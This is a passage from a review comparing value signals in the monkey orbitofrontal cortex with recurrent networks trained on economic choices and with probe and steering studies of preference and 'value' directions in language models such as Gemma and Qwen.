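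Sripada also distinguishes a common currency for options from a "meta-level" currency, on which separate systems, such as habit and deliberation, compete for control of behaviour. Two systems might evaluate options in incompatible ways and still compete on this shared scale. This is an answer to critics who point out that dissimilar brain systems do not seem to share a currency.

This reply makes it harder to say what result would refute the hypothesis as a whole, because it allows value to operate in either phase and at either level. But the separate claims are testable, since an immediate devaluation test can detect value in the decision phase before any new learning. The satiety and stimulation experiments support a decision-phase signal for food and drink in monkeys. The dopamine neurons' prediction errors are the best candidate for a learning-phase signal. There is no comparable evidence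 about either phase for choices between jobs or candidates.

### Which signal a network would have to match

A researcher who reports that a network matches "the brain's value signal" could mean any of several things:

| Signal | Where researchers found it | When it occurs | What a counterpart in a network would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer value | Single OFC neurons in monkeys | Before the choice | Follow one option's worth whatever the alternative, and adjust to the range on offer |
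| Chosen value | Single OFC neurons in monkeys | As the choice is made | Respond equally to equally valued options of different kinds |
| Value relative to similar options | vmPFC in human fMRI | While the person evaluates an option | Rescale between types of option |
| Liking for the options as a whole | Human EEG | Soon after the options appear | Rise when all the options are good, whichever one wins |
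| Reward prediction error | Dopamine neurons and ventral striatum | When an outcome or a cue to it arrives | Change what the system does next time |

A network could match one of these and none of the others. Some networks trained on economic choices develop units that resemble the OFC's cell types, which would be evidence about the decision phase but not about learning. A language model that represents different outcomes on a single scale would resemble the vmPFC more closely if that scale shifted with the type of option.

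A good fit to the wrong signal could be misleading. Suppose a network's activity predicts a person's brain activity while she reads menus. The fit might be excellent because both rise when every dish on a menu sounds delicious. The network could still have no information about which dish she will order.

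## Recurrent networks trained on economic choice tasks

Researchers can give an artificial network the same kind of juice offers that a monkey gets, reward it for its choices, and then look for units that resemble the cell types in the OFC. They have mostly used recurrent networks, in which each unit's activity depends partly on the other units' activity a moment earlier. This allows the network to hold one offer in memory until another arrives.

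Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, built theirs from 256 simple units and ran them in steps of 20 simulated milliseconds. If $x_t$ is the list of the units' firing rates at step $t$, the next rates are

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + 0.2\,\big[W_{\text{rec}}\,x_t + W_{\text{in}}\,u_t + b + \text{noise}\big]_+$$

Here $u_t$ is the input, such as the amounts of juice on offer. The weights $W_{\text{in}}$ connect the input to the units, the recurrent weights $W_{\text{rec}}$ connect the units to one another, and $b$ is a constant for each unit. The plus sign on the brackets means that negative totals count as zero, because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. A unit firing at 0.5 rises to 0.6 if the total in its brackets is 1, and falls to 0.4 if the total is zero. To resemble the cortex, Battista and colleagues made 80% of the units purely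 excitatory and 20% purely inhibitory.

### From offers to a choice

Suppose a unit of juice C earns the network 2 points and a unit of juice E earns 1. The experimenter sets these values but never includes them in the input, so the network has to learn them from its rewards.

A trial begins with a signal to wait, much as a monkey has to keep its eyes on a central spot. A cue for the type of task follows, and then the offers, for example 3 units of C with an 80% chance of delivery and 6 units of E with a 70% chance. The network receives these four numbers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. At every step it outputs probabilities for waiting, taking C and taking E. If it chooses too early, it loses a point and the trial stops. Otherwise it has up to a second to respond. Taking C yields 6 points 80% of the time, or 4.8 on average, and taking E yields 4.2 on average.

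Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected value of

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that later rewards count slightly less. A separate output, called the critic, learns to predict $R_t$. Early in training, when the network picks at random, these two offers earn 4.5 points on average, and an accurate critic would predict about that much. C then turns out 0.3 better than predicted on average, and E 0.3 worse. The training procedure makes an action more likely when it does better than predicted and less likely when it does worse, so over many trials the network shifts towards C. The gap between outcome and prediction does the job of a reward prediction error.

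### A value network that makes no choices

*Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song et al., 2017) was the starting point for this work. It used two recurrent networks. A decision network chose between the offers, and a value network predicted the reward from the decision network's activity and actions. The units in both networks had adjustable gates that controlled how fast each unit changed and how strongly other units affected it.

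Song et al. set the rewards so that 1 unit of juice A was worth 2.2 units of juice B. After training, the network's choices implied an exchange rate of 2.0. When they set the rate to 4.1, the choices implied 4.0. In the value network, about 60% of the active units varied with the value of one of the offers, 20% with the value of the chosen offer, and 20% only with which juice the network chose. These three types of unit match the types of cell found in monkey orbitofrontal cortex.

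However, the value network only helps the decision network learn, and deleting it after training would not change any choices. Song et al. point out that damage to the OFC or the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that include the striatum) sometimes impairs learning but not the performance of a task already learned. But a value network that does not affect choices directly is hard to reconcile with the stimulation experiments in monkeys, where a current in the OFC biased choices on the same trial. Battista and colleagues cite those experiments as a reason for having one network both choose and predict reward.

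### How one circuit values and compares

Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks, each on five tasks. The standard task offered different amounts of two goods. The other four tasks each added uncertain delivery, bundles of two goods, a third option, or a delay between the offers. Training stopped once a network completed at least 99% of trials without choosing early and picked the best offer in at least 90% of those. They then inferred relative values from the networks' choices, as they would for a monkey, and the inferred values closely matched the ones they had set.

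The networks reproduced several findings from the OFC. While the offers were on display, the share of units tracking offer value peaked first, followed by the share tracking chosen value and then the share tracking the choice. Some units fired faster as value rose and others fired more slowly, as in monkeys. At the peak, around 40–50% of units tracked the main variables, similar to the share in the OFC. This last match is weak evidence, because a unit counted as tracking a variable if the variable explained just 0.5% of the variation in its activity. In a smaller group of units, one variable explained at least half the variation, and these units tended to track that variable alone.

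Battista and colleagues removed all the recurrent connections to find out where the networks computed value. The networks could no longer choose, but their activity still contained information about the offers' values. The researchers conclude that the input weights compute the values and the recurrent connections compare them.

Valuing a risky offer means multiplying quantity by probability, but connections between units can only add. The threshold in the update equation lets units approximate multiplication. For example, a unit could add quantity and probability, each scaled from 0 to 1, and output the amount by which the total exceeds 1. Like multiplication, this gives 1 when both are 1 and 0 when either is 0. When both are 0.5, it gives 0 instead of 0.25, but more units with other weights and thresholds can reduce the error. In the networks without recurrent connections, activity followed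 the product significantly better than the sum.

The input weights also store the network's preferences. Battista and colleagues trained another 50 networks on the risky task, each with a different value for one of the goods. The average input weight for the quantity of that good accounted for 84% of the variation in its value as inferred from the networks' choices.

The networks compare goods through inhibition. Excitatory units that favour good C drive inhibitory units, which mainly suppress the excitatory units that favour good E, and vice versa. A small advantage for one good therefore grows until the network chooses it. This inhibition also explains why some units fire more slowly as value rises, even though every input is excitatory. When the researchers silenced those units, the networks made worse choices in all five tasks.

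Ten more networks learned the risky task from offers in which quantity and probability never varied together. They then chose accurately when both varied. Battista and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that the networks had learned something equivalent to multiplication. The result rules out a table of memorised offers, but because the goods were familiar and only the combinations were new, it doesn't show how a network would value a juice that had never earned it any points.

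A single network handled all five tasks partly by reusing the same units. Silencing one group of units disrupted every task. Silencing a second group mainly affected choices with a delay between the offers, and silencing a third mainly affected choices among three goods. Networks trained only on three-way choices could also do the standard and risky tasks without further training, but networks trained only on the standard task failed when the offers came one after the other, because their training had never required them to remember an offer.

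These tasks reward every choice in the same points, whatever the good, so the experimenter has already solved the problem of how to compare unlike things. The networks don't have to solve it themselves, even though their shared mechanism for valuing goods and bundles looks like a common currency.

### Task states and the striatum

The rival theory that the OFC represents the state of the current task has network models too. In 2018 Zhewei Zhang and colleagues proposed one based on a reservoir, a recurrent network whose random internal connections never change. Reward-based training adjusts only the connections from the reservoir to the output layer, which makes the choice. The reservoir's activity mixes the present input with traces of recent events, including whether the last choice earned a reward. Different situations in a task therefore produce different patterns of activity, and the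 output layer can learn a suitable response to each. The model reproduced some features of OFC activity, although its internal connections were not trained to represent value.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, argue that the two theories are compatible. In their network, an input layer represents the features of an item, such as how healthy or tasty a food is, and a second layer combines them into a value, so an experimenter could read both from the same region. The model also explains why overall OFC activity rises with value in brain scans even though about half of the individual neurons in monkeys become less active. In simulations where total activity correlated with value as weakly as it does in scans, between 49.8% and 65.6% of units correlated positively with value, compared with 53.8% of neurons in a set of monkey recordings. The researchers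 didn't train these networks to seek reward, so this resemblance doesn't depend on anything like pursuit.

There is much less evidence about the striatum. Song et al. mention findings that striatal signals seem better suited to adjusting the tendency to act than to storing the values of actions, but they compared their trained units only with recordings from the cortex.

### Adapting to gains and losses

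Cells in the OFC adjust to the range of values on offer. Jean Daunizeau's group in Paris has studied why, using a network without recurrent connections. In *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard and colleagues, 2024), the network receives the possible gain and loss of a gamble with even odds. Separate units for gains and losses feed integration units, whose combined output is the value of the gamble. An integration unit's activity can only lie between 0 and 1. If its input is too strong, it stays near 1 for almost every gamble and so carries little information. The network therefore keeps adjusting its own connections, roughly in proportion to

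$$(1 - 2z)\,x$$

where $z$ is the activity of an integration unit and $x$ that of a unit feeding it. The connection weakens when $z$ is above 0.5 and strengthens when it is below. The rule requires neither a reward nor a correct answer.

Brochard and colleagues tested the idea on existing data from two groups of 54 people, who each accepted or refused 256 gambles in a scanner. Both groups faced losses of $5 to $20, but gains were $5 to $20 in one group and $10 to $40 in the other. Among gambles with average payoffs that both groups encountered, people used to the larger gains accepted 41% and the others 54%. The group offered larger gains gave losses about 1.5 times the weight of gains, while the other group weighted them almost equally. The two groups had been equally loss averse over the first 16 gambles, so the difference seems to have come from what they were offered.

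The researchers fitted an adapting network and a fixed one to each person's choices, then ran both on the gambles the other group had faced. The adapting networks correctly predicted that people used to larger gains would accept fewer of the shared gambles, by about 6 percentage points. The fixed networks predicted that they would accept about 10 points more. Although people's choices could distinguish between the two mechanisms, comparing the networks' activity with scans of the OFC could not, because both versions matched the scans about equally well.

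The scans did count against another explanation, in which the separate gain and loss units adapt but the integration units don't. That explanation predicts that patterns in the OFC distinguish gains more sharply when gains vary more widely. In the lateral OFC, the patterns distinguished them less sharply.

### Learning a monkey's mistakes

*Irrational decisions reflect robustness constraints on value computations implemented by orbitofrontal circuits* (Bénon, Pessiglione and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from two monkeys that chose between gambles for juice. Pictures showing the probability and amount of each option appeared one at a time, and the monkey could choose once it had seen two. About 20% of the monkeys' choices were irrational, meaning they went against expected value.

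The researchers first trained small recurrent networks to output the correct expected values, without using rewards or the monkeys' choices. They built 1,000 networks of each of ten types. Five types computed a value for each option, and five computed only the difference in value. The types also differed in whether they identified the options as left and right, first and second, or attended and unattended.

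All ten types of network learned to make the same choices, but only two became more like the OFC on both measures. The measures compared which pictures evoked similar patterns of activity across neurons and how traces of earlier pictures persisted. The two successful types received the options labelled as first and second, and produced values labelled as attended and unattended. Types that received the options labelled as left and right tended to become less like the OFC on both measures. The comparison did not settle what the OFC computes, because one of the successful types valued each option and the other computed only the difference.

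Bénon and colleagues then retrained the recurrent connections of these two types to predict the monkeys' actual choices. Accuracy rose from 79% to about 83%, and networks retrained on one monkey also predicted the other monkey's choices better than the rational networks did. In the retrained networks, later pictures only partly correct the information from earlier ones, so the value can depend on the order in which the same facts appear. The monkeys' choices showed a similar bias.

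Retraining also made the networks more similar to the OFC on the measure of persisting traces, although the researchers had not trained them on any recordings. The networks resembled the OFC more than they resembled two other frontal areas. In vision and language, networks that perform better tend to resemble the brain more. An earlier version of the study, *Biological profits of irrational computations in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Bénon and Daunizeau, 2025), notes that this relationship did not hold here, since the networks that made the same mistakes as the monkeys matched the brain better.

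The retrained networks were also more resistant to damage, making rational choices more often than the original networks after the researchers removed 10% to 50% of the units. Bénon and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured OFC circuits that survive injury, with some irrational choices as a side effect, but they describe this argument as theoretical. The tiny p-values come from comparing thousands of simulated networks, so they provide little evidence about whether the results would hold for a third monkey.

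### How much the task explains

OFC-like units might be a sign of something like pursuit if they appear only in networks that learn from reward, but they more likely reflect what the task requires if they appear in almost any network that can do it. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because its gated network was trained on a different objective, which penalized each step of deliberation. At every step, the network could either sample a noisy estimate of one option's value or commit to a choice.

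| Network | What it learned from | Similarity to the OFC |
|---|---|---|
| Song et al. | Reward, with a separate value network | Three types of cell |
| Battista and colleagues | Reward, with one network for everything | Three types of cell, peaking in sequence |
| Brochard and colleagues | People's choices, with self-adjusting connections | Three types of cell; patterns in human scans |
| Bénon and colleagues | Correct expected values, then monkeys' choices | Three types of cell; patterns across neurons |
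| Chen and colleagues | Reward minus the cost of deliberating | Activity that alternates between the two options' values |

The three types of cell appear in networks with or without reward-based training, gates or recurrent connections. A network that does the task has to take in the offers and put out a choice. If it also has a critic, the critic has to predict the coming reward, which is close to the value of the option the network will choose. It would therefore be surprising not to find units related to offer value, choice and chosen value. Brochard and colleagues call the cell types in their network a "non-specific byproduct" of units that each respond to a mixture of inputs. Even the untrained networks of Bénon and colleagues bore some resemblance to the OFC, because they too responded to the pictures.

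The task does not fully determine a network's internal activity, though, since the ten types of network in that study made the same choices with different activity. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) gave identical recurrent networks a perceptual task in which a cue indicated which of two noisy signals to judge. Some networks learned from reward and others from the correct answers, and both methods could produce high accuracy. During a long stimulus, activity in the reward-trained networks often settled into a rhythm, especially when the signals were ambiguous, while activity in the other networks nearly always settled into a steady pattern. The researchers did not compare either kind of network with brain recordings, so it is unknown which is more like a brain.

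More specific similarities, such as the alternation in Chen and colleagues' network, are therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the cell types are. As in the OFC of deliberating monkeys, the network's activity switched between options less often when the chosen option was worth more, and more often on trials that ended in a mistake. The network could in principle have done the task without switching, but it could sample only one option at a time, which made switching likely.

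None of these similarities is good evidence of shared motivation. If a monkey treats 3 units of apple juice as equal to 1 of grape, its choices reveal how much it values each juice. The networks in these studies were trained to make such trade-offs, so the same result shows only that training worked. Battista and colleagues' networks did develop some preferences that nobody chose for them. On average they were neutral towards risk, but some were slightly cautious, treating a 50% chance as though it were about 44%, and others leaned towards risk. Each network's attitude was similar across tasks. The researchers attribute these differences between networks to chance variation in the starting weights and the order of the trials.

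The networks would also fail an immediate devaluation test. Battista and colleagues' networks receive quantities, probabilities, the signal to wait and the task cue as inputs, none of which corresponds to thirst. If juice C suddenly became worthless, a trained network would keep choosing it until further training changed the weights. An experimenter could add an input for thirst and vary the rewards to match, but the network would then learn its response to thirst the same way it learned its exchange rates.

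### Which mechanisms are enough

These models can be useful without sharing a monkey's motives, because they can show which mechanisms are enough to produce value-based choices. Barack credits earlier modelling by Aldo Rustichini and Padoa-Schioppa, who built the OFC's value cell types into their network by hand, with showing that these cells are sufficient. In a preprint of their study, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2025) object that the earlier model made offer value cells purely excitatory and chosen value cells purely inhibitory, and had all of them respond only positively to value. The networks they trained chose well without this strict separation, so it is not necessary for value-based choice.

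A mechanism that is sufficient in a simulation may not be the one the brain uses, but experimenters can test its predictions. Battista and colleagues predict that silencing the OFC neurons that fire more slowly as value rises would make an animal's choices worse. They also predict that animals learn to avoid risk through changes in the connections that carry probability information into the decision circuit. Pessiglione and Daunizeau found that removing units from a recurrent version of their model produced cyclic preferences, as damage to the OFC does in people.

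Satiety changes the responses of OFC neurons within a session, so it could also be used to test Battista and colleagues' idea that input connections store preferences. If the idea is right, either those connections change within minutes or a separate signal about the animal's state alters their effect. A separate signal would allow the old preference to return as soon as the monkey was thirsty again, without relearning.

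## The search for a value signal inside language models

Recurrent networks trained on juice offers can easily compare goods because the experimenter assigns every good a reward in the same units. A language model chooses between tasks that differ far more, such as writing a sonnet and formatting a spreadsheet, and its developers don't normally train it on the relative value of such tasks. If its activations still place these tasks on one scale, and its choices depend on that scale, the model has something like a common currency that no experimenter built in.

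Such a signal would have to meet four requirements. It should cover different kinds of options, because a number that only ranks poems can't be used to choose between a poem and a proof. It should grow with the strength of the preference, so that a task the model nearly always picks scores well above one it picks slightly more than half the time. When the model's preferences change, its signal for an unchanged option should change too. Finally, altering the signal should alter the choice. A probe can test the first three, but testing the fourth requires an intervention such as steering.

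### A preference direction in Gemma

Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety trained probes to predict which conversations a model would say it preferred, but did not steer along the directions they found. Gilg and colleagues trained preference probes and also steered along the resulting directions. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real users' requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. The researchers then used Thurstone's method to fit a utility for each task from the models' choices.

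They then showed the models each task on its own and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. A linear probe trained on 4,000 tasks predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. Because the model saw only one task at a time, the probe's estimate could not depend on the alternative, much like the activity of offer value cells in a monkey's OFC. Hayden and Niv say a theory of value needs this kind of number.

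The probe might still have been detecting only the topic of each task. Gilg and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on topics left out of its training. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that summarises a text as a list of numbers and makes no choices. This probe predicted utilities less well than the probes on the models' own activations, especially for unfamiliar topics. However, the encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference probe did when the researchers took both readings at the end of the user's turn.

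A simple baseline can also show that a probe's target is trivial. *Before the Choice* (2026) set out to test whether a model represents where a rejected option would have led. In all 300 pilot worlds, the answer corresponded to the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A system could have answered correctly by finding that number, so the study dropped this target before recording any activations.

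The scores from Gilg and colleagues' probe also changed with the model's preferences. When the prompt included a sentence such as "You adore cheese", the model chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe scored them higher. Across the targeted tasks, the correlation between the change in score and the change in choices was about 0.95. In a subtler version, the researchers gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography and altered only the sentence about the character's interests. The probe picked out the matching task from among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

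When a prompt tells a model that it adores cheese, the model's response may only show that it knows what a cheese lover would do. Cases where the prompt doesn't settle the choice are more informative, such as when a character who loves mathematics and hates cheese gets a maths problem about cheese. The probe's scores followed the model's choices in these cases too, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.88. The probe's direction therefore reflects how the model weighs competing considerations, though these could still be a character's considerations.

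### Steering the choice

For the causal test, the researchers showed Gemma two tasks, added the preference direction to its activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. They did this for 150 pairs of tasks, in both orders. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time at the strongest setting against it, and about 99% of the time at the strongest setting in its favour. The added vector's length was at most 6% of the average length of the activations, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, but that choice can't account for an effect this large.

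Steering on one task alone produced about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's value reliably made Gemma less likely to choose it, while raising the value made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest the increase was small because most harmless tasks are already near the top of the scale.

Another experiment suggests that Gemma stores its decision in its activations at the end of the prompt. The researchers showed it a pair of tasks in reverse order, copied those activations, and pasted them into a run with the original order. This flipped the choice in 57% of cases. Pasting activations into a prompt with two unrelated tasks still flipped the choice about 31% of the time, so the copied activations partly encoded something like "take whichever task is second".

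The pasting worked only at layers later than those where the steering worked. Gemma thus seems to evaluate the tasks first and then store a choice, much as offer-value signals in the OFC peak before choice signals. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any system that compares two options before answering has to work in roughly this order.

### The limits of the result

Amplifying the preference direction can control Gemma's choices, but when Gilg and colleagues removed it from the model's activations, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. Other directions seem to carry some of the same information. After removing the first direction, the researchers could train a new probe that did almost as well on familiar topics, though much worse on unfamiliar ones.

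In the control condition, removing a random direction changed up to a quarter of the choices. This is puzzling because each activation vector has 5,376 dimensions, so one might expect removing any single random direction to make little difference. Gilg and colleagues suggest that random directions overlap with others that the model uses. That may be true, but then it is also unclear how much one can conclude from removing the preference direction.

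Monkeys with damage to the central OFC also keep their basic food preferences and show a deficit only when a food loses its value. A closer parallel would be to remove the direction from Gemma and then change what it prefers.

The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering moved Qwen's choices by at most six percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma at the same strength. Much stronger steering didn't help. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some of its parts, and steering along a single direction tends to work less well in such models. Still, the result shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee control over choice.

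Williams calls the study the strongest evidence so far of something like a decision-phase common currency in a language model, but thinks it has found at most part of the mechanism. The choices also required no effort or sacrifice from the model. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write better entries to win outcomes they preferred, so a signal that controls which task a model picks may have no effect on how hard the model works.

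### The same direction in different characters

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction tracked only the default assistant's preferences or also those of other personas. They prompted Gemma to play six other personas, including a mathematician who scorns creative writing, a slacker who hates effort and a sadist named Damien Kross. The sadist's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the sadist's choices worse than chance. But when the researchers applied the assistant's probe to activations recorded while Gemma played the sadist, its predictions correlated weakly but positively with the sadist's preferences (0.24).

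The researchers also compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless responses. Under the assistant, harmless responses scored 4.5 points higher, and under the sadist, harmful ones scored 1.2 points higher. The text encoder's scores did not reverse. The probe's scores reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the reading after the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's turn in both models, the gap narrowed but didn't reverse.

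Steering with the assistant's direction changed every persona's choices, on average from about 5% to 95%. It could make even the sadist choose a harmless task, so the direction does not simply increase obedience to the persona prompt.

However, the personas only partly share a scale. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one non-default persona to another, its predictions correlated more strongly with the first persona's preferences (0.67) than with the second's (0.43). They also fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, which put the character in the weights and not just in the prompt. Probes then failed to transfer between the sadist and the default assistant in either direction (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). In Llama 3.1 8B, though, a probe trained on the default assistant transferred to fine-tuned characters.

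A shared direction that gives different scores under different personas could be a general mechanism for valuation, where the persona determines the preferences. Similarly, a monkey uses the same OFC neurons when it is thirsty and when it has had enough. The direction could also be a general mechanism for working out what a given character would choose, as an actor does for every part. Under both interpretations, the scores should change with the persona and steering should change the choice, so these results can't distinguish between them. A probe trained on the assistant persona may be a poor measure of other personas, so a researcher has to record activations and choices under the same persona.

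### Liking or assent

Even within one persona, a direction that predicts choices may track something other than preference. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At one layer, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's judgement.

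Steering along the direction also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. When the model had to pick one of two words, steering shifted its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged how positive words were, the words' positions along the direction correlated at 0.96 with their positions along a separate direction for pleasantness.

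The direction that looks like a value signal also tracked truth in a test of claims about the alphabet. Lu and colleagues had the model check claims such as that a comes before b, and found a direction that separated the true ones from the false ones. The claims' positions along this truth direction and along the original one correlated at 0.995. They therefore call the original direction the Valence-Assent Axis, where assent means agreement that a claim is true. Steering the model along this axis could make it argue for falsehoods. In one example, it justified putting "ice" before "house" in alphabetical order by stating that i comes before h.

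The figure of 0.995 probably overstates the overlap between value and truth. Claims about the alphabet are either true or false and differ in little else, so their activations are likely to form two clusters. The claims' positions along any two directions that separate the clusters will be highly correlated, even if the directions are quite different.

Assent is also a poor proxy for liking. A passenger may believe that her flight has been cancelled and hate the news. Assent and liking mostly go together in Lu and colleagues' tasks, because supporting a statement, calling a headline positive and confirming a fact are all ways of saying yes. To separate them, an experimenter could use unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods. "Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people" should score high on a direction for assent and low on one for liking, and "No child has ever died of measles" should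 show the reverse pattern.

Gilg and colleagues trained their preference probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. The average scores for the two differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The probe may still be measuring value, because one version of the test asked the model to say the statement, and an honest assistant would presumably prefer to say something true. When the prompt cast Gemma as a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher by almost the same margin. But the text encoder separated true statements from false ones about as well, and an instruction to lie also reversed its scores, so the test can't establish that the probe measures a preference for honesty.

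The evidence from tasks is more useful here because a request to write a story, unlike a claim, can't be true or false. If a probe predicts choices between such requests, and keeps predicting them as preferences change, it must be tracking more than truth.

### Value as the chance of success

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. If a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the final answer will be correct. This is different from subjective value, since a student may be almost certain to pass an exam that she considers pointless.

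Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use "value" in the reinforcement-learning sense. They trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether the model would answer correctly. They then discarded the activations that this network relied on least, and found that it could make its predictions from fewer than 1% of them. They call the remaining activations "value neurons". A neuron here is one number in the list of activations at a given layer.

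Before the model had written anything, the value neurons' predictions were modestly accurate. Given one question that the model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the value neurons scored the first higher 67% of the time, on average across four models and two benchmarks. Guessing would achieve 50%, and question length alone achieved 62%.

The striking result came from zeroing 1% of the activations in a single layer while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on competition math problems. The table shows the average over four early layers.

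| Activations set to zero | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random choice | 74.6% |
| Those that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Those ranked highest by a standard measure of importance (Wanda) | 65.8% |

Setting the value neurons in the second layer to zero cut the score on these problems to 37.0%, but moved scores on two tests of factual recall by only about three or four points, one up and one down. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward. The damage could also be general but mild, because a long solution gives a damaged model many more chances to go wrong than recalling a fact, which takes only a few words.

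The researchers call the evidence preliminary and point out two problems. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with the few that have unusually large activations, and removing those could cripple a model regardless of what they represent.

Xu and colleagues also looked for a counterpart to the reward prediction error. At each paragraph break in a solution, they had the model finish the solution several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. If $\hat{V}_t$ is the share of correct completions after paragraph $t$, the temporal-difference error is

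$$\delta_t = \gamma\hat{V}_t - \hat{V}_{t-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the model would have been right in 3 of 10 completions before a paragraph and in 8 of 10 after it. The paragraph then has an error of +0.5. This is the formula for dopamine neurons at a moment when no reward has yet arrived.

A small set of activations predicted these errors for paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. One of these "dopamine neurons" peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The researchers also used the predictions to choose among four possible next steps at each paragraph break. With this method, three models solved 72% of problems on average, compared with 66% when the choice was random.

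Xu and colleagues show that an experimenter can use the signal from a language model's "dopamine neurons" to guide a search, but not that the model learns from it. In animals, the prediction error that dopamine neurons signal changes what the animal does next time, so the name suggests more than the experiments establish.

The signal may also be unrelated to the model's own aims, because the experimenter decides what counts as success. One could test this by instructing the model to answer wrongly. A signal that tracks the model's current goal should then rise as the model approaches a wrong answer, while a signal that tracks correctness should fall.

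### Confidence without desirability

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested more directly whether a signal for success also represents what a model prefers. They used 300 conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 played the part of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in a guessing game. The player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 in reply. Eventually it works out the rule. In the next paragraph the player writes, the researchers compared Qwen's activations before and after the dash:

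$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average over tokens, and the researchers averaged $v$ over all the conversations. They call the resulting direction the value axis, and it should represent the difference between not yet having succeeded and having succeeded.

When Qwen worked on competition mathematics, its activations along this axis dropped just before it backtracked with a word such as "Wait". Steering towards low value made Qwen backtrack, while steering towards high value made it persist with its current approach and predict more often that its answer would be right.

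The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", whenever it appeared in a list. The preferred word had the highest value in its list 21% of the time before training, which is close to chance, and 36% of the time afterwards. The training also affected unrelated work. Copies told to use their preferred word in variable names wrote code with fewer comments. Qwen also wrote fewer comments when the researchers steered it towards high value.

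However, raising an option's value within the prompt did not make the model pick that option more often. This failure is informative because steering along the same axis does work in Qwen3-8B, where it changes backtracking. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action, not how desirable the word is. In Gemma, steering the preference direction on an option's words did make the model pick that option more often, which is a good reason not to treat all these "value" directions as equivalent.

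### Reward in an emoji maze

The guessing game used rewards that the model could read in the conversation. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, studied rewards that adjust a model's weights. They wanted rewards with no emotional associations, so they trained models to walk through a maze of emoji. At each turn, a line of text listed the emoji in each direction, and the model chose a direction. Moving onto a ruler earned a positive reward, moving onto a card index earned a penalty, and moving onto a receipt earned almost nothing. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji led to the same effects.

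After training, the researchers averaged the activations for moves onto the ruler and subtracted the average for other moves, then did the same for the card index. The two directions were nearly opposite. Steering along the ruler direction made models express more positive sentiment and more confidence in their answers, even on subjects unrelated to mazes. Steering along the card index direction had the reverse effects and also caused loops of self-correction. On mathematics and general knowledge questions, activations along the axis were higher for correct answers, even among answers given with similar confidence.

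Steering also had these effects in models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training had recruited an existing axis, which they call functional welfare, meaning the model's own estimate of its success in pursuing its goals. Similar behaviour occurs without steering. According to *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, Gemma 3 acts increasingly frustrated when its answers are repeatedly rejected.

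The axis may not be specific to reward. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), reports that most of the effects remain when reinforcement learning is replaced with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples. Han also doubts that the trained model "likes" the rewarded ruler emoji outside the maze, though he and his colleagues did not study this rigorously.

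Williams objects that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how a game is going without feeling much about it. People may also feel most anxious when they are about to get what they want. His other objections matter more for the question of motivation. Han and colleagues don't report separate values for the available moves, which a model would need in order to compare them. They also don't show that the signal changes later choices, as a learning-phase currency should.

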